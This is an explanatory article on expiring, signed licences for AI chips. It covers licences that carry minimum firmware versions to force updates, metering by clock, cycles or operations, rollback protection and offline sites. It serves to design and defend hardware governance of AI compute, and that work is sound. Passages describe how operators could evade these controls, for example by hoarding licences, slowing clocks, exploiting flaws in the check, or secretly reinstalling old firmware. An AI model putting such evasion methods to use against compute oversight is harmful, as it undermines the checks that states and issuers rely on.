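# Expiring licences for AI chips: how they force firmware updates, how long they should last, and how they reach offline sites

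## What a chip licence is and where the idea came from

A chip licence is a small, digitally signed file that an AI chip checks before it will work. The file permits a limited amount of use. When that runs out, the chip stops or slows down until somebody supplies a new file. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip does the checking itself and the file can arrive by any route, including a memory stick carried into the building. They have published a series of papers on it since January 2024, at first mainly treating it as a way to make smuggled chips useless. But a licence can also specify the oldest version of the chip's built-in code that it works with, so the owner has to install updates to keep the chip running.

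Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the size of AI training runs and writes the cap into the code that AI chips run. Or suppose a cap is already in force and someone finds a flaw that lets owners evade it. Both cases require new code, but thousands of chips already sold are running the old code. The manufacturer can publish an update but cannot make anyone install it. Operators, who run the chips in data centres, may well prefer the old version because it permits more. Even operators who accept the rule may put off an update that interrupts paying work.

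Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that voluntary updates are enough if outsiders only want to know which set of rules a chip is following, but not if the chip has to follow the new rules. Waiting for old chips to wear out is slow. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, they estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale.

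### Chips, keys and firmware

The chips in question are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the large amounts of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. NVIDIA's H100, which appears in nearly every paper on this subject, has 80 billion transistors, and a leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 H100s. Governments find AI accelerators attractive to regulate because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts AI accelerators at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A rule about them therefore need not affect laptops or phones.

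Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip, or on the small controllers around it, and handles basic jobs such as starting up. An accelerator usually has several components with their own firmware. Firmware is harder for owners to replace than ordinary software, because a chip with the right protections will run it only if the manufacturer has signed it.

That signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. The chip needs to hold only the public key, which is of no practical help in making new signatures, so an owner who wants to cheat and manages to read the key out still cannot forge one.

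Secure boot uses such a signature at start-up. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and will not start if the check fails. This blocks firmware that an owner has written or modified, but not the manufacturer's older firmware, which still has a valid signature. Rollback protection blocks older firmware by storing a minimum version number on the chip. This number can only go up, and the chip will not start any firmware with a lower number. According to an NVIDIA product brief cited in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), the H100 has both protections.

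Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to old firmware after an update, but it doesn't force the owner to install the update. If the owner never installs it, the chip never raises the minimum firmware version it accepts, so the old firmware still starts.

Outsiders can at least detect this through attestation, in which a chip produces a report on its own state, such as its firmware version, and signs it with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a record of each chip's public key, so an inspector can tell a genuine report from a fake one. A regulator can therefore learn that a site is behind on its updates, but still has to act, which may be difficult if the site is in another country.

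This is harder still if the site is air-gapped, meaning its machines have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Some AI developers want to work this way to protect their models from theft. Nobody outside such a site can push an update to its chips or send them a command to shut down. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes the same point about stolen chips, since an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no network. Petrie's solution is a dead man's switch, like the handle in a train cab that stops the train when the driver lets go. The issuer, meaning whoever signs the licences, sends the chip permission to continue, and the chip stops if that permission doesn't arrive.

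### Licence, meter and action

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described the parts that any chip licensing scheme needs, and later papers have largely used the same breakdown. O'Gara and colleagues summarise the parts as a licence, a meter, and a way to throttle the chip when the licence runs out.

The licence states how much work the chip may do. Petrie's 2024 example contains only a signature, a number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock), the identity number of the one chip it is for, and a serial number that lets the chip reject a licence it has already used. It allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

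The meter counts use against this allowance. It might count ticks, hours, units of energy, arithmetic operations or the volume of data moving to and from memory. Modern accelerators already track many of these quantities for other reasons. In Petrie's design, the chip goes through secure boot, checks its memory for a valid, unused licence, adds the allowance to the meter and starts work. When the meter has run down to zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. An operator who has loaded several in advance may not notice the change.

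Designers must also choose what the chip does when its licence expires and it has no other. Petrie's chip stops computing until it gets a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms of this general sort, reports that the chip in the RAND version falls back to 1% of its normal performance. A designer could also restrict only a single function, such as memory transfers. The difference between zero and 1% probably has little practical effect for an operator training a large model, but it matters more to someone who needs the machine to stay responsive while waiting for a new licence.

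### Export licences and software subscriptions

A chip licence is a file that the chip's circuits read. The term can be confusing because the trade in AI chips also involves export licences, which are documents giving a government's legal permission to ship goods to a buyer abroad. The circuits have no access to an export licence, and O'Gara and colleagues say explicitly that the two kinds of licence are unrelated.

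An export licence also controls a chip mainly before it leaves the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre for the inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China. Under offline licensing, those chips would have stopped working when their allowance ran out, if the issuer had noticed the move and withheld the next licence. Governments can combine the two kinds of licence by making an export licence conditional on the chip having the offline licensing mechanism.

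A software subscription is a closer comparison. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares a periodically renewed chip licence with the product licences that unlock proprietary software, and Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of its processors. The mechanics are similar, but a subscription mostly has to hold against customers who would rather not pay, and a vendor can tolerate some piracy. A governance licence may have to hold against a company or state that has physical possession of the chip, a laboratory and a strong reason to break the lock. Most work on chip security, as O'Gara and colleagues note, has aimed to protect the user from attackers, but here the user may be the attacker. The issuer could also be someone other than the seller, such as a regulator or several governments acting together.

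### How the proposal developed

American export controls prompted the idea. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers them, tightened its limits on AI chips and invited proposals for hardware features that could stop a chip from being useful for training large, dangerous models. Chips with such features might be exempt from some of the controls.

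*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published on 8 January 2024, contributed the basic architecture. It proposed a security module on every high-end AI chip that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date and, where the rules require one, its operating licence is current. This design already made updates compulsory. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, they wrote, users "would have no choice but to update". The firmware check and the licence check were still separate conditions.

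RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* came out ten days later. It is the source of the division into licence, meter and action, and it lists things a meter might count.

Both reports surveyed a wide field, but in April 2024 Petrie covered offline licensing alone and added a worked design, kept as simple as possible, that a manufacturer might install on already-sold chips with a firmware update. Petrie roughly guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and acknowledged that the design would be open to physical attack.

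An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, shifted the aim from granting permission to enforcing rules. It proposed a secure processor beside each AI chip that would enforce whatever rules several parties had agreed on, with new firmware issued periodically as the rules changed. Firmware updates would therefore put new agreements into effect, rather than just maintain the chip. Holding an unexpired licence was only one of the intended rules. That December, the second CNAS paper listed two purposes for offline licensing: stopping unauthorised use and forcing users to keep their chips updated.

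A three-part report, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA and published in 2025, then developed the flexHEG idea. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposed that the processor block the chip if its firmware has not been updated within a set period, such as three months. The technical part, by Petrie and Aarne, combined the two conditions of the first CNAS report by having each licence specify a minimum firmware version. The part on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), added a way for states to extend the life of existing firmware when they cannot agree on its replacement.

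In a September 2025 paper, Petrie addressed a weakness of the firmware design, in which an attacker who defeats one check defeats the whole scheme. He proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which needs its own licence and controls circuitry the chip cannot work without. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly half a percent of an H100's transistors.

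Work in 2026 has mostly borrowed or refined the idea. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that shutting down an entire chip is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system, so it argues for limits that apply only when needed. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies offline licensing to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Each licence has a budget and an expiry date. People decide online, at intervals, whether to sign the next one. Between these decisions, the hardware counts each use of the model against the budget without a network connection. Use is also subject to a ceiling that no licence can raise.

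### What exists today

No AI chip on sale in December 2026 is known to enforce a governance licence. The flexHEG memo gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. In April 2026 Ansari still rated off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", the survey's grade for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), published a month later, also finds no such mechanism on current hardware.

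NVIDIA has a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, and that NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it. For government audits, the tool verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, which is close to attestation. CBS News mentions no licence or expiry date. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is also about tracking chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

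It is less clear whether manufacturers could add licensing to chips already in use. In 2024, Petrie thought they could do this within a year on any chip with secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that owners cannot tamper with. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* says that many types of chip now in service lack the necessary firmware. Both claims can be true, because Petrie's covers only chips that have the required features. Even for the H100, Petrie could not tell from public documents how much protected memory was free to record used licences, though NVIDIA could presumably settle that question quickly.

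If the mechanism has to be built into new chips instead, it would take roughly four to eight years from when a manufacturer starts serious work for chips with the mechanism to displace older ones at the leading edge. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to get it into all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall behind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that data centres will still keep running chips without such a mechanism for a substantial period, even if every new chip has one.

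## How a minimum firmware version makes an update compulsory

Petrie and Aarne make updates compulsory by adding a minimum firmware version to the chip licence. The chip still stops when it has run too long without a new licence, but it also won't work if its firmware is older than that minimum. To force an update, the issuer stops signing licences that work with the old firmware.

### What the licence contains

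Petrie and Aarne describe this idea in one paragraph. Most of the detail comes from Petrie's 2024 design, which has no minimum firmware version. Combining the two gives a licence with five fields.

| Field | What it does | What an operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | Ties the licence to one chip | Run thousands of chips on one licence |
| Licence ID or nonce | Makes the licence usable only once | Load the same licence again and again |
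| Allowance or expiry date | Limits how much or how long the chip may work | Never ask for another licence |
| Minimum version | Sets the oldest firmware the licence works with | Keep renewing on old firmware |
| Signature | Shows that the issuer wrote the licence and nobody has altered it | Write licences at home |

A chip can stop an operator from reusing a licence in two ways. If licences have numbered IDs, the chip stores the highest ID it has accepted and rejects any that isn't higher. This takes memory that the owner can't rewrite, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits available. With a nonce, the chip generates a random number, the operator sends it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence that works only with that number. Petrie's 2025 design uses 128-bit nonces, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an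 old one is about 10<sup>-25</sup>. But the issuer can't prepare a licence until the chip has generated its nonce.

### The order of the checks

The sequence below adds a minimum version to the checks in Petrie's 2024 design. It starts after secure boot.

```
when the chip starts, or when its allowance reaches zero:

    for each licence in memory, lowest licence ID first:
        if the signature does not match the issuer's key:     skip it
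        if the device ID is not this chip's ID:               skip it
        if the licence ID is not above the highest used:      skip it
        if the allowance is not a sensible positive number:   skip it
        if the minimum version is above the running version:
            keep the licence, unused
            report which firmware version it needs
            skip it

        record the licence ID as used
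        add the allowance to the meter
        work until the meter reaches zero, then start again

    if no licence passes:
        do no work, but still accept new firmware and licences
```

A licence can be genuine, unused and meant for this chip, and still fail because the chip's firmware is too old. The licence should remain usable after that failure, so the chip has to check the firmware version before it records the licence as used. Otherwise, an operator who tried the licence before updating would have to ask for another. A chip that has stopped working must also still be able to take an update, or one missed deadline would disable it for good.

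Petrie's 2024 design could discourage early updates, because the chip loses whatever is left of its allowance when it powers off. If installing firmware means restarting the chip, an operator who updates halfway through a licence loses the other half and needs a new licence immediately. The operator would lose less by waiting until the licence has nearly run out. The issuer could fix this by replacing the lost allowance free of charge. The chip could also save its meter reading, but only if it has rewritable memory that the owner can't tamper with.

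### Rollback protection, minimum version and expiry

Rollback protection stops a chip from going back to an older firmware version, a minimum version stops it from staying on its current one, and expiry makes it return for a new licence.

Suppose the manufacturer introduced licensing in version 4 of the firmware. On a chip without rollback protection, the operator could reinstall version 3, which has no licence check, so the minimum version in a licence would have no effect. To prevent this, Petrie recommends raising the stored version number in the factory on new chips. Owners of older chips would raise it when they first install the licensing firmware, and then prove by attestation that they had.

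If the licence has no minimum version, the operator can renew every 90 days and run version 7 for the life of the chip. Rollback protection has no effect because the operator never tries to install an older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting chips through a firmware update combined with rollback protection, for example to block training spread over more than 16 processors. This restricts only the chips that have received the update.

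If licences never expire, an operator who has one that works with firmware version 7 can use it forever. The issuer may require version 8 in every later licence, but the operator has no reason to load one.

A minimum version also closes a gap in rollback protection that Petrie points out. Suppose version 7 has a security hole that version 8 fixes. A chip last updated to version 5 can still install version 7, because 7 is above its stored number, and its owner can then stay on version 7 and exploit the hole indefinitely. Petrie (2024) proposes testing every release thoroughly and telling owners to update if a flaw still turns up. If every new licence requires version 8, owners must update to keep their chips running.

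### A 90-day example

Consider a chip whose licence is valid for 90 calendar days.

| Day | Event | What the chip can run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer signs a licence with minimum version 7 | Version 7 or later |
| 10 | The manufacturer releases version 8 | Version 7 or later |
| 20 | The issuer begins to require version 8 in all new licences | Version 7 or later |
| 90 | The licence expires | Nothing, until it has version 8 and a new licence |

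The new minimum has no effect on this chip until the chip needs a new licence, 70 days after the issuer's decision. The issuer can't recall the old licence. It could sign a replacement with the higher minimum on day 20, but the operator controls what reaches the chip and can withhold the replacement.

Other chips may take longer, since one that got its licence on day 19 can run version 7 until day 109. If renewals are spread evenly, about half of all chips can still run version 7 on day 65. The issuer could instead make all licences expire on the same date so that all chips switch together, but every operator would then need a new licence at once.

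The delay could be even longer if the licence limits the amount of use instead of setting an expiry date. An operator could then get a second licence on day 19, save it until the first runs out on day 90, and use version 7 until about day 180. To limit hoarding, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. The issuer therefore has to track how much unused permission each operator holds, as well as the length of each licence.

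Whether 70 days is too long depends on what the update is for. If version 8 lowers the permitted size of a training run, a developer could start a run on day 15 and finish it on day 85 under the old limit. If version 8 closes a security hole, anyone who knows of it has until day 90 to exploit it. But operators also get those 70 days to test the new firmware before their business depends on it.

### Does the operator really have to update?

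The claim that this arrangement makes an update compulsory rests on five premises:

1. The chip does no useful work without a valid licence.
2. Every licence runs out, and only the issuer can make a new one.
3. After a certain date, every new licence requires version 8.
4. A chip can't get past the version check unless it is running version 8 or later.
5. The operator would rather run version 8 than leave the chip idle.

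If all five are true, the operator will install version 8 by the time the last old licence expires, but any of the five could be false.

A chip needs a licence only if its firmware already checks for one, so licensing can't force the update that first adds it to a chip already in use. Petrie suggests requiring that update by law, or making it a condition of keeping the warranty or of favourable treatment on future chip exports. These measures would probably work on a large company that plans to buy more chips, but have almost no effect on a smuggler. New chips avoid the problem if they leave the factory with licensing installed and older firmware blocked.

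A chip without a licence may also do some useful work if it falls back to a baseline ruleset. An operator who accepts the restrictions can then refuse every update. Petrie and Aarne regard this as a major downside of a fallback. If someone finds a security flaw in the fallback code, it can be fixed only with the operator's cooperation.

Licences run out only if the chip measures time or use correctly. The issuer controls new licences only while its private key stays secret, because someone who stole the key could sign licences with any minimum firmware version.

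The issuer can require version 8, but only the manufacturer can supply it. If the issuer raises the minimum before the manufacturer has finished version 8 for a particular model, chips of that model will stop and their owners will be unable to fix them. Operators will also press for exceptions. A large operator may say that version 8 breaks its software and ask for one more licence for version 7. That may be true, but if the issuer agrees too readily, the update becomes voluntary again. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, lowering the minimum won't help chips that have already raised their stored version number, so their owners will have to wait for version 9.

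The premise about getting past the version check seems to me the weakest, especially for security fixes. In a firmware-only design, the old firmware compares its version number with the minimum in the licence. If the flaw in version 7 lets an operator skip the licence check, requiring version 8 has no effect on that operator, because the flawed code is supposed to enforce the requirement. So CNAS's claim that users would have no choice but to update doesn't hold for flaws in the check itself.

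CNAS's design reduces this problem by having its separate security module check the version, so a hole in the chip's main firmware need not affect the check. However, the module's own code must also be correct. Petrie and colleagues discuss a permanent layer of firmware for a related purpose, limiting what future updates can do, and warn that making such code perfectly correct from the start is quite difficult. Comparing two version numbers is much simpler than enforcing such limits, so the module's code for the check is more likely to be correct.

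The last premise, that the operator would rather update than leave the chip idle, is safe for a cloud company that loses money whenever its chips are idle. It may be false for a state that is close to finishing a training run it considers decisive. That state could use its chips until day 90 and then let them stop. A thief who can't get a new licence on any version has no reason to update either. In these cases the chip stops without receiving the new firmware. That may satisfy an issuer who only wants to prevent chips from breaking the new rule, though they could still break it until day 90.

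For commercial operators whose chips already check for licences, then, the argument is fairly strong, except against a flaw in the check itself.

### Voluntary updates and attestation

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if updates are voluntary, the rules can only become more permissive, because owners will install only the updates that benefit them. Voluntary updates could be useful if the first rules were very strict. After a serious AI incident, for instance, states might ban all computing jobs above a moderate size on new chips and then permit particular kinds one by one. Owners would want those updates, and wouldn't have to worry that a later one might force their chips to report to somebody. But voluntary updates don't work if states want to start with loose rules and tighten them as evidence of danger comes in.

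With attestation, each state or company reports the firmware version on its chips, and the others threaten to retaliate if it falls behind. The same report describes two ways to cheat. If chips can return to older firmware, a state can install the update, produce the attestation and then secretly reinstall the old version. If rollback protection prevents this, a state can quietly delay its update until the others have installed theirs. It alone can then break the new rules, because the others can't return to the old firmware.

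A minimum version reduces the advantage of going last but doesn't remove it. In the 90-day example, an operator who renewed on day 19 can use version 7 until day 109, while a competitor who renewed on day 21 must already have version 8. But the delay has a limit that the issuer can calculate in advance, whereas attestation alone sets no limit. Attestation also works only if the chips are available for checking, and an owner might claim that some were lost in transit when they are in a secret data centre. If those chips needed licences, they would stop working when their current licences expired.

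Still, there are good reasons to prefer attestation. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips that only verify what their owners have done give states no new coercive power. They also think that verification without forced updates is probably the best way to avoid chips that make their users report home. Owners who want to offer stronger assurance could make a binding commitment by locking their chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and letting others confirm it.

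The threat of retaliation might also be enough to keep states to an agreement. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to estimate when states would comply. In the model, the others must detect cheating early enough that the cheater has no more than a 75% chance of winning the AI race. States must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and must not value winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. The model simplifies the choices and outcomes, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. But it suggests that compulsory updates matter most when cheating is hard to detect or a short lead is very valuable.

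Attestation is also closer to being available, since manufacturers already sell chips that support it for shared cloud computing. Ansari describes a substantial but narrowing gap between this and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

An issuer could combine the two methods by asking for an attestation of firmware version 8 before signing each licence. The licence would then need no minimum version, which would suit the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design, since they check a licence's signature and nonce but not the firmware version. But the site would have to send out a report before every renewal. With a minimum version in the licence, the chip does the comparison itself and nothing has to leave the site.

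### Firmware that expires

The expiry date can also go in the firmware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each update specify its own lifetime, which the chip tracks with an onboard clock. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update before it runs out, the chip locks down or falls back to its baseline ruleset. The first versions might last only a month, so that fixes for early bugs reach every chip quickly. Later versions could last longer, though lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI begins to change faster.

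This is simpler in one respect, because the same signed file can go to every chip of a given model, so nobody has to produce a separate licence for each device or record which licences it has used. It also gives the people who sign updates less power over individuals. Petrie and colleagues note that a set of rules would normally be the same for everybody, while an operating licence can target a particular device or company.

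The same feature is a disadvantage if the chip has been stolen, because a thief can install the public update and keep the chip running. With a licence, the issuer can refuse to renew it for that chip.

Firmware expiry also forces the signers to keep publishing. Even if version 7 is still satisfactory when its lifetime ends, they must release a replacement or sign an extension, or every chip running it will lock down. With licences, the issuer can keep renewing them for years with the minimum at version 7, until there is something to change.

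Neither method can bring forward a deadline that the chip has already accepted. If version 7 has a 90-day lifetime and someone finds a flaw on day 20, the owner can wait the remaining 70 days before updating, just as with a 90-day licence.

### Freeze attacks on ordinary software

Ordinary computers can also get stuck on old software, though usually against their owners' wishes. The Update Framework, a published specification for secure software updates, has a defence against this. Work on the framework began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

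In a freeze attack, someone who controls the connection keeps sending a computer the same files it has already seen. The signatures are valid, so the computer accepts the files and acts as if no update exists. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends something older than what the computer already has. Checking for older files doesn't stop a freeze, because the repeated files are no older than the ones the computer has. Rollback protection doesn't make a chip's owner update for the same reason, since keeping the installed firmware isn't a return to an older version.

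The Update Framework's *Security* page gives the general principle that "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." The framework applies this to freeze attacks with a small timestamp file, which an automated process re-signs frequently. The file has a version number, an expiry date and a fingerprint of another file that lists the current versions. The computer checks the signature, then that the version number hasn't gone down, and then the expiry date. If the file has expired, the computer abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack. The attacker can still block the update but can no longer hide that something is wrong.

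A chip licence with a minimum version follows the same principle, but the chip has to stop working when the licence expires. The Update Framework assumes that the computer's owner wants the update and that the attacker is someone else, so a warning is enough and the software on the computer decides what to do next. With a chip licence, the person holding back the update may be the operator, who would willingly ignore a warning.

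*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of The Update Framework (TUF) and says it addresses "a pretty narrow threat model". That may be fair for ordinary software when owners want their updates. But for AI chips under rules that some operators dislike, the main threat is that operators will hold back updates.

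Frequent signing also carries more risk for chip licences. The Update Framework keeps its timestamp key on a connected machine so that signing can be automatic, but gives that key very little authority, so a thief couldn't use it to approve new software. A stolen licence-signing key couldn't approve new firmware either, since that takes the manufacturer's key, but a thief could use it to keep every chip running on version 7.

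The Update Framework also guards against a fast-forward attack, in which someone raises a version number so far that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. A licence issuer could cause a similar problem by mistyping a chip's minimum version as 800 instead of 8. If the chip copied that number into its rollback protection, it could no longer start any existing firmware. The framework can recover by replacing the keys and deleting the stored records, but a chip that stores the number in one-way fuses can't undo it. It is therefore safer for the minimum in a licence to apply only to that licence, and for the stored number to rise only when the owner installs new firmware. The issuer can then correct the mistake by sending another licence.

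## How a chip knows that its licence has run out

A new minimum firmware version affects a chip only when its old licence expires, so the chip has to detect the expiry reliably. The operator may want to delay this, and controls the chip's power supply, its surroundings and everything connected to it. The published designs use four measures.

| Measure | The licence has expired when | The chip stores | In a power cut | While the chip is idle |
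|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The clock reaches the expiry date | The expiry date and a running clock | The clock stops unless it has a battery | The licence keeps running out |
| Clock cycles | Cycles since loading equal the allowance | The cycles left | The cycles left vanish unless the chip has saved them | The count slows or stops |
| Operations | Operations since loading equal the allowance | The operations left | The operations left vanish unless the chip has saved them | The count stops |
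| Licences used | The chip has no room to record another one | The highest licence ID used | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Any of the first three measures can end a single licence. A count of licences limits how many times the chip can ever renew, but something else must decide when each licence ends.

### Calendar time

A chip can check whether its licence has run out by comparing the end date in the licence with a real-time clock, which keeps the date even while the chip is off. A licence that ends on 31 March ends that day whether or not the chip has been used. No other way of measuring a licence's term gives the issuer a fixed date by which every working chip must have updated its firmware.

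The difficulty is keeping the clock accurate. It needs constant power, including during shipping and storage, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the chip's protective enclosure. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the flexHEG design, also calls for the tamper detection to cover the clock.

An operator might try to slow the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power. A clock that runs 1% slow adds only about 22 hours to a 90-day licence, but one that runs at half speed adds 90 days. O'Gara and colleagues propose correcting the clock for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's keys if sensors detect abnormal conditions.

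Film and music companies already depend on clocks like this. PlayReady, Microsoft's copy-protection system for media, requires a device to have a trusted clock that is already set before it can use a licence with an expiry date, according to Microsoft's *License and Policies*. Microsoft's *trusted clocks* page says the clock can be either a tamper-resistant hardware clock that takes its time from an approved service or an "anti-rollback clock", which is meant to stop people from turning the time back.

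A chip also needs a rule for what to do when its clock has lost the time. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* describes media licences in which the seller can allow a grace period. The device estimates the time from the last secure time it stored and keeps playing for a set number of hours. That is reasonable for a rented film, but the operator of an AI chip could drain the battery on purpose and claim the grace period repeatedly, unless the chip kept a permanent record of each use. It would be safer for the chip to stop until it receives a signed message with the correct time. That message would need a nonce, or the operator could save an old message and use it to set the clock back.

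Strict clock checks also cause trouble for honest customers. NVIDIA sells licences for software that divides one data-centre chip between several virtual machines (simulated computers). A customer's machine can't get a licence if its clock differs from the licence server's by more than 10 minutes. A common cause is failure to adjust for daylight saving time.

### Clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, chose to measure a licence's length in clock cycles. Every AI chip can already count them, and they are the closest substitute for hours of running. More detailed measures seemed unnecessary because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. A chip probably also has several internal clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one.

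Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The same licence would last 8.2 days at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of the older NVIDIA A100. An operator can therefore make a licence last longer by slowing the chip, but the licence still allows the same number of cycles.

Idle time is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne warn that with a cycle counter, an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up running time. Suppose an issuer gives each of 10,000 chips enough cycles for 90 days, and the operator runs only half of the chips. If the issuer stops renewing on day 90, those 5,000 chips stop, but the other 5,000 can then run for 90 days on the old firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, which would help only if the issuer can check them.

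How easily an operator can do this depends on what happens to unused cycles. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses them when it powers off, so the operator would have to keep the chip powered with its clock stopped or slowed, or keep the licence file without loading it. A real-time clock could prevent operators from holding licence files for later because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, it would let a licence carry a last date for activation, even if the chip measures use in some other way after that.

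### Operations

Counting arithmetic operations comes closer to what many regulators want to limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a fixed budget of operations, so that a training run above a certain size can't go ahead without renewed permission.

The H100 already has counters that could be adapted for metering, which Ansari considers the cheapest route. But they are the weakest option against a determined cheat, because they were designed for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces. O'Gara and colleagues want separate "secure meters" that users can't reset, except for events such as a licence renewal. The designer must also decide which operations to count. Chips have separate circuits for whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, so a meter on only one of them would miss any work the operator moved to the other.

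Even a perfect count of the operations on each chip doesn't show how large a training run is. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations uses 10<sup>21</sup> on each of 100,000 chips, but only 10<sup>20</sup> on each of a million. A per-chip budget that stops the first run halfway would let the second finish.

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count operations across a whole cluster. Each chip's guarantee processor, the secure processor in the flexHEG design, keeps a list of how many operations every contributing chip has done, and sends the list with any data it passes on. The entries have to stay separate so that operations aren't counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a single total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true figure is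 3,000. A list covering a million sources would take roughly 30 megabytes.

In this scheme a restart sets the chip's count to zero, but it also wipes the data that the count refers to. The operator could still save a half-trained model elsewhere and load it again as if it were new. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the system delay it, perhaps by three months for very large runs.

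### One licence from start to finish

Petrie's 2024 design combines a cycle meter with a permanent record of used licences. The meter is empty when the chip starts. Once the example licence passes the chip's checks, the chip records the licence's ID, adds 10<sup>15</sup> cycles to the meter and runs for 6.8 days before it needs another licence. It must record the ID before starting work, or the operator could use most of the allowance, cut the power and load the same licence again.

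The chip also has to compare the meter with zero often enough to stop on time. An attacker might find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison, so Petrie suggests tying the comparison to frequent operations that are difficult to disable. If the chip has several meters and their readings differ, it has to penalise the operator, for example by discarding the remaining allowance, because a warning alone wouldn't deter someone who was tampering with the meter.

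### Refusing a used licence

A licence is a file, so an operator can keep as many copies as they like. Copies do no harm if the licence expires on a calendar date, because loading it twice doesn't change the date. If the licence grants an allowance instead, each reuse would give the operator another 6.8 days, so the chip has to recognise licences it has already accepted.

Ordinary flash memory isn't good enough for this record, because the operator could copy its contents before using a licence and write them back afterwards. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, since the old record's signature is also genuine.

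Petrie's preferred solution is the kind of memory used for rollback protection, made of electronic fuses that the chip can burn but not restore. These fuses run out quickly, because recording each new licence burns at least one, however the designer encodes the number. A set of 64 fuses can therefore record at most 64 licences, whereas 64 bits of normal memory can count to about 18 quintillion because each bit can switch back and forth.

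Suppose a chip has 64 spare bits, which is within the range Petrie guesses. Over five years, they allow one licence every 28.5 days. Since 64 of the example licences would last only 14 months of continuous running, each licence would have to allow about 4.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles instead to cover the five years. Weekly licences would need about 260 bits over the same period, and daily ones about 1,830, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 in the 2025 design.

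The amount of spare memory therefore limits how often an issuer can force updates. With 64 bits, the issuer can require a new licence about once a month on average. It can do so more often in an emergency, but that leaves fewer updates for the chip's later years. If memory runs short, Petrie suggests making each licence larger, which also makes every update slower.

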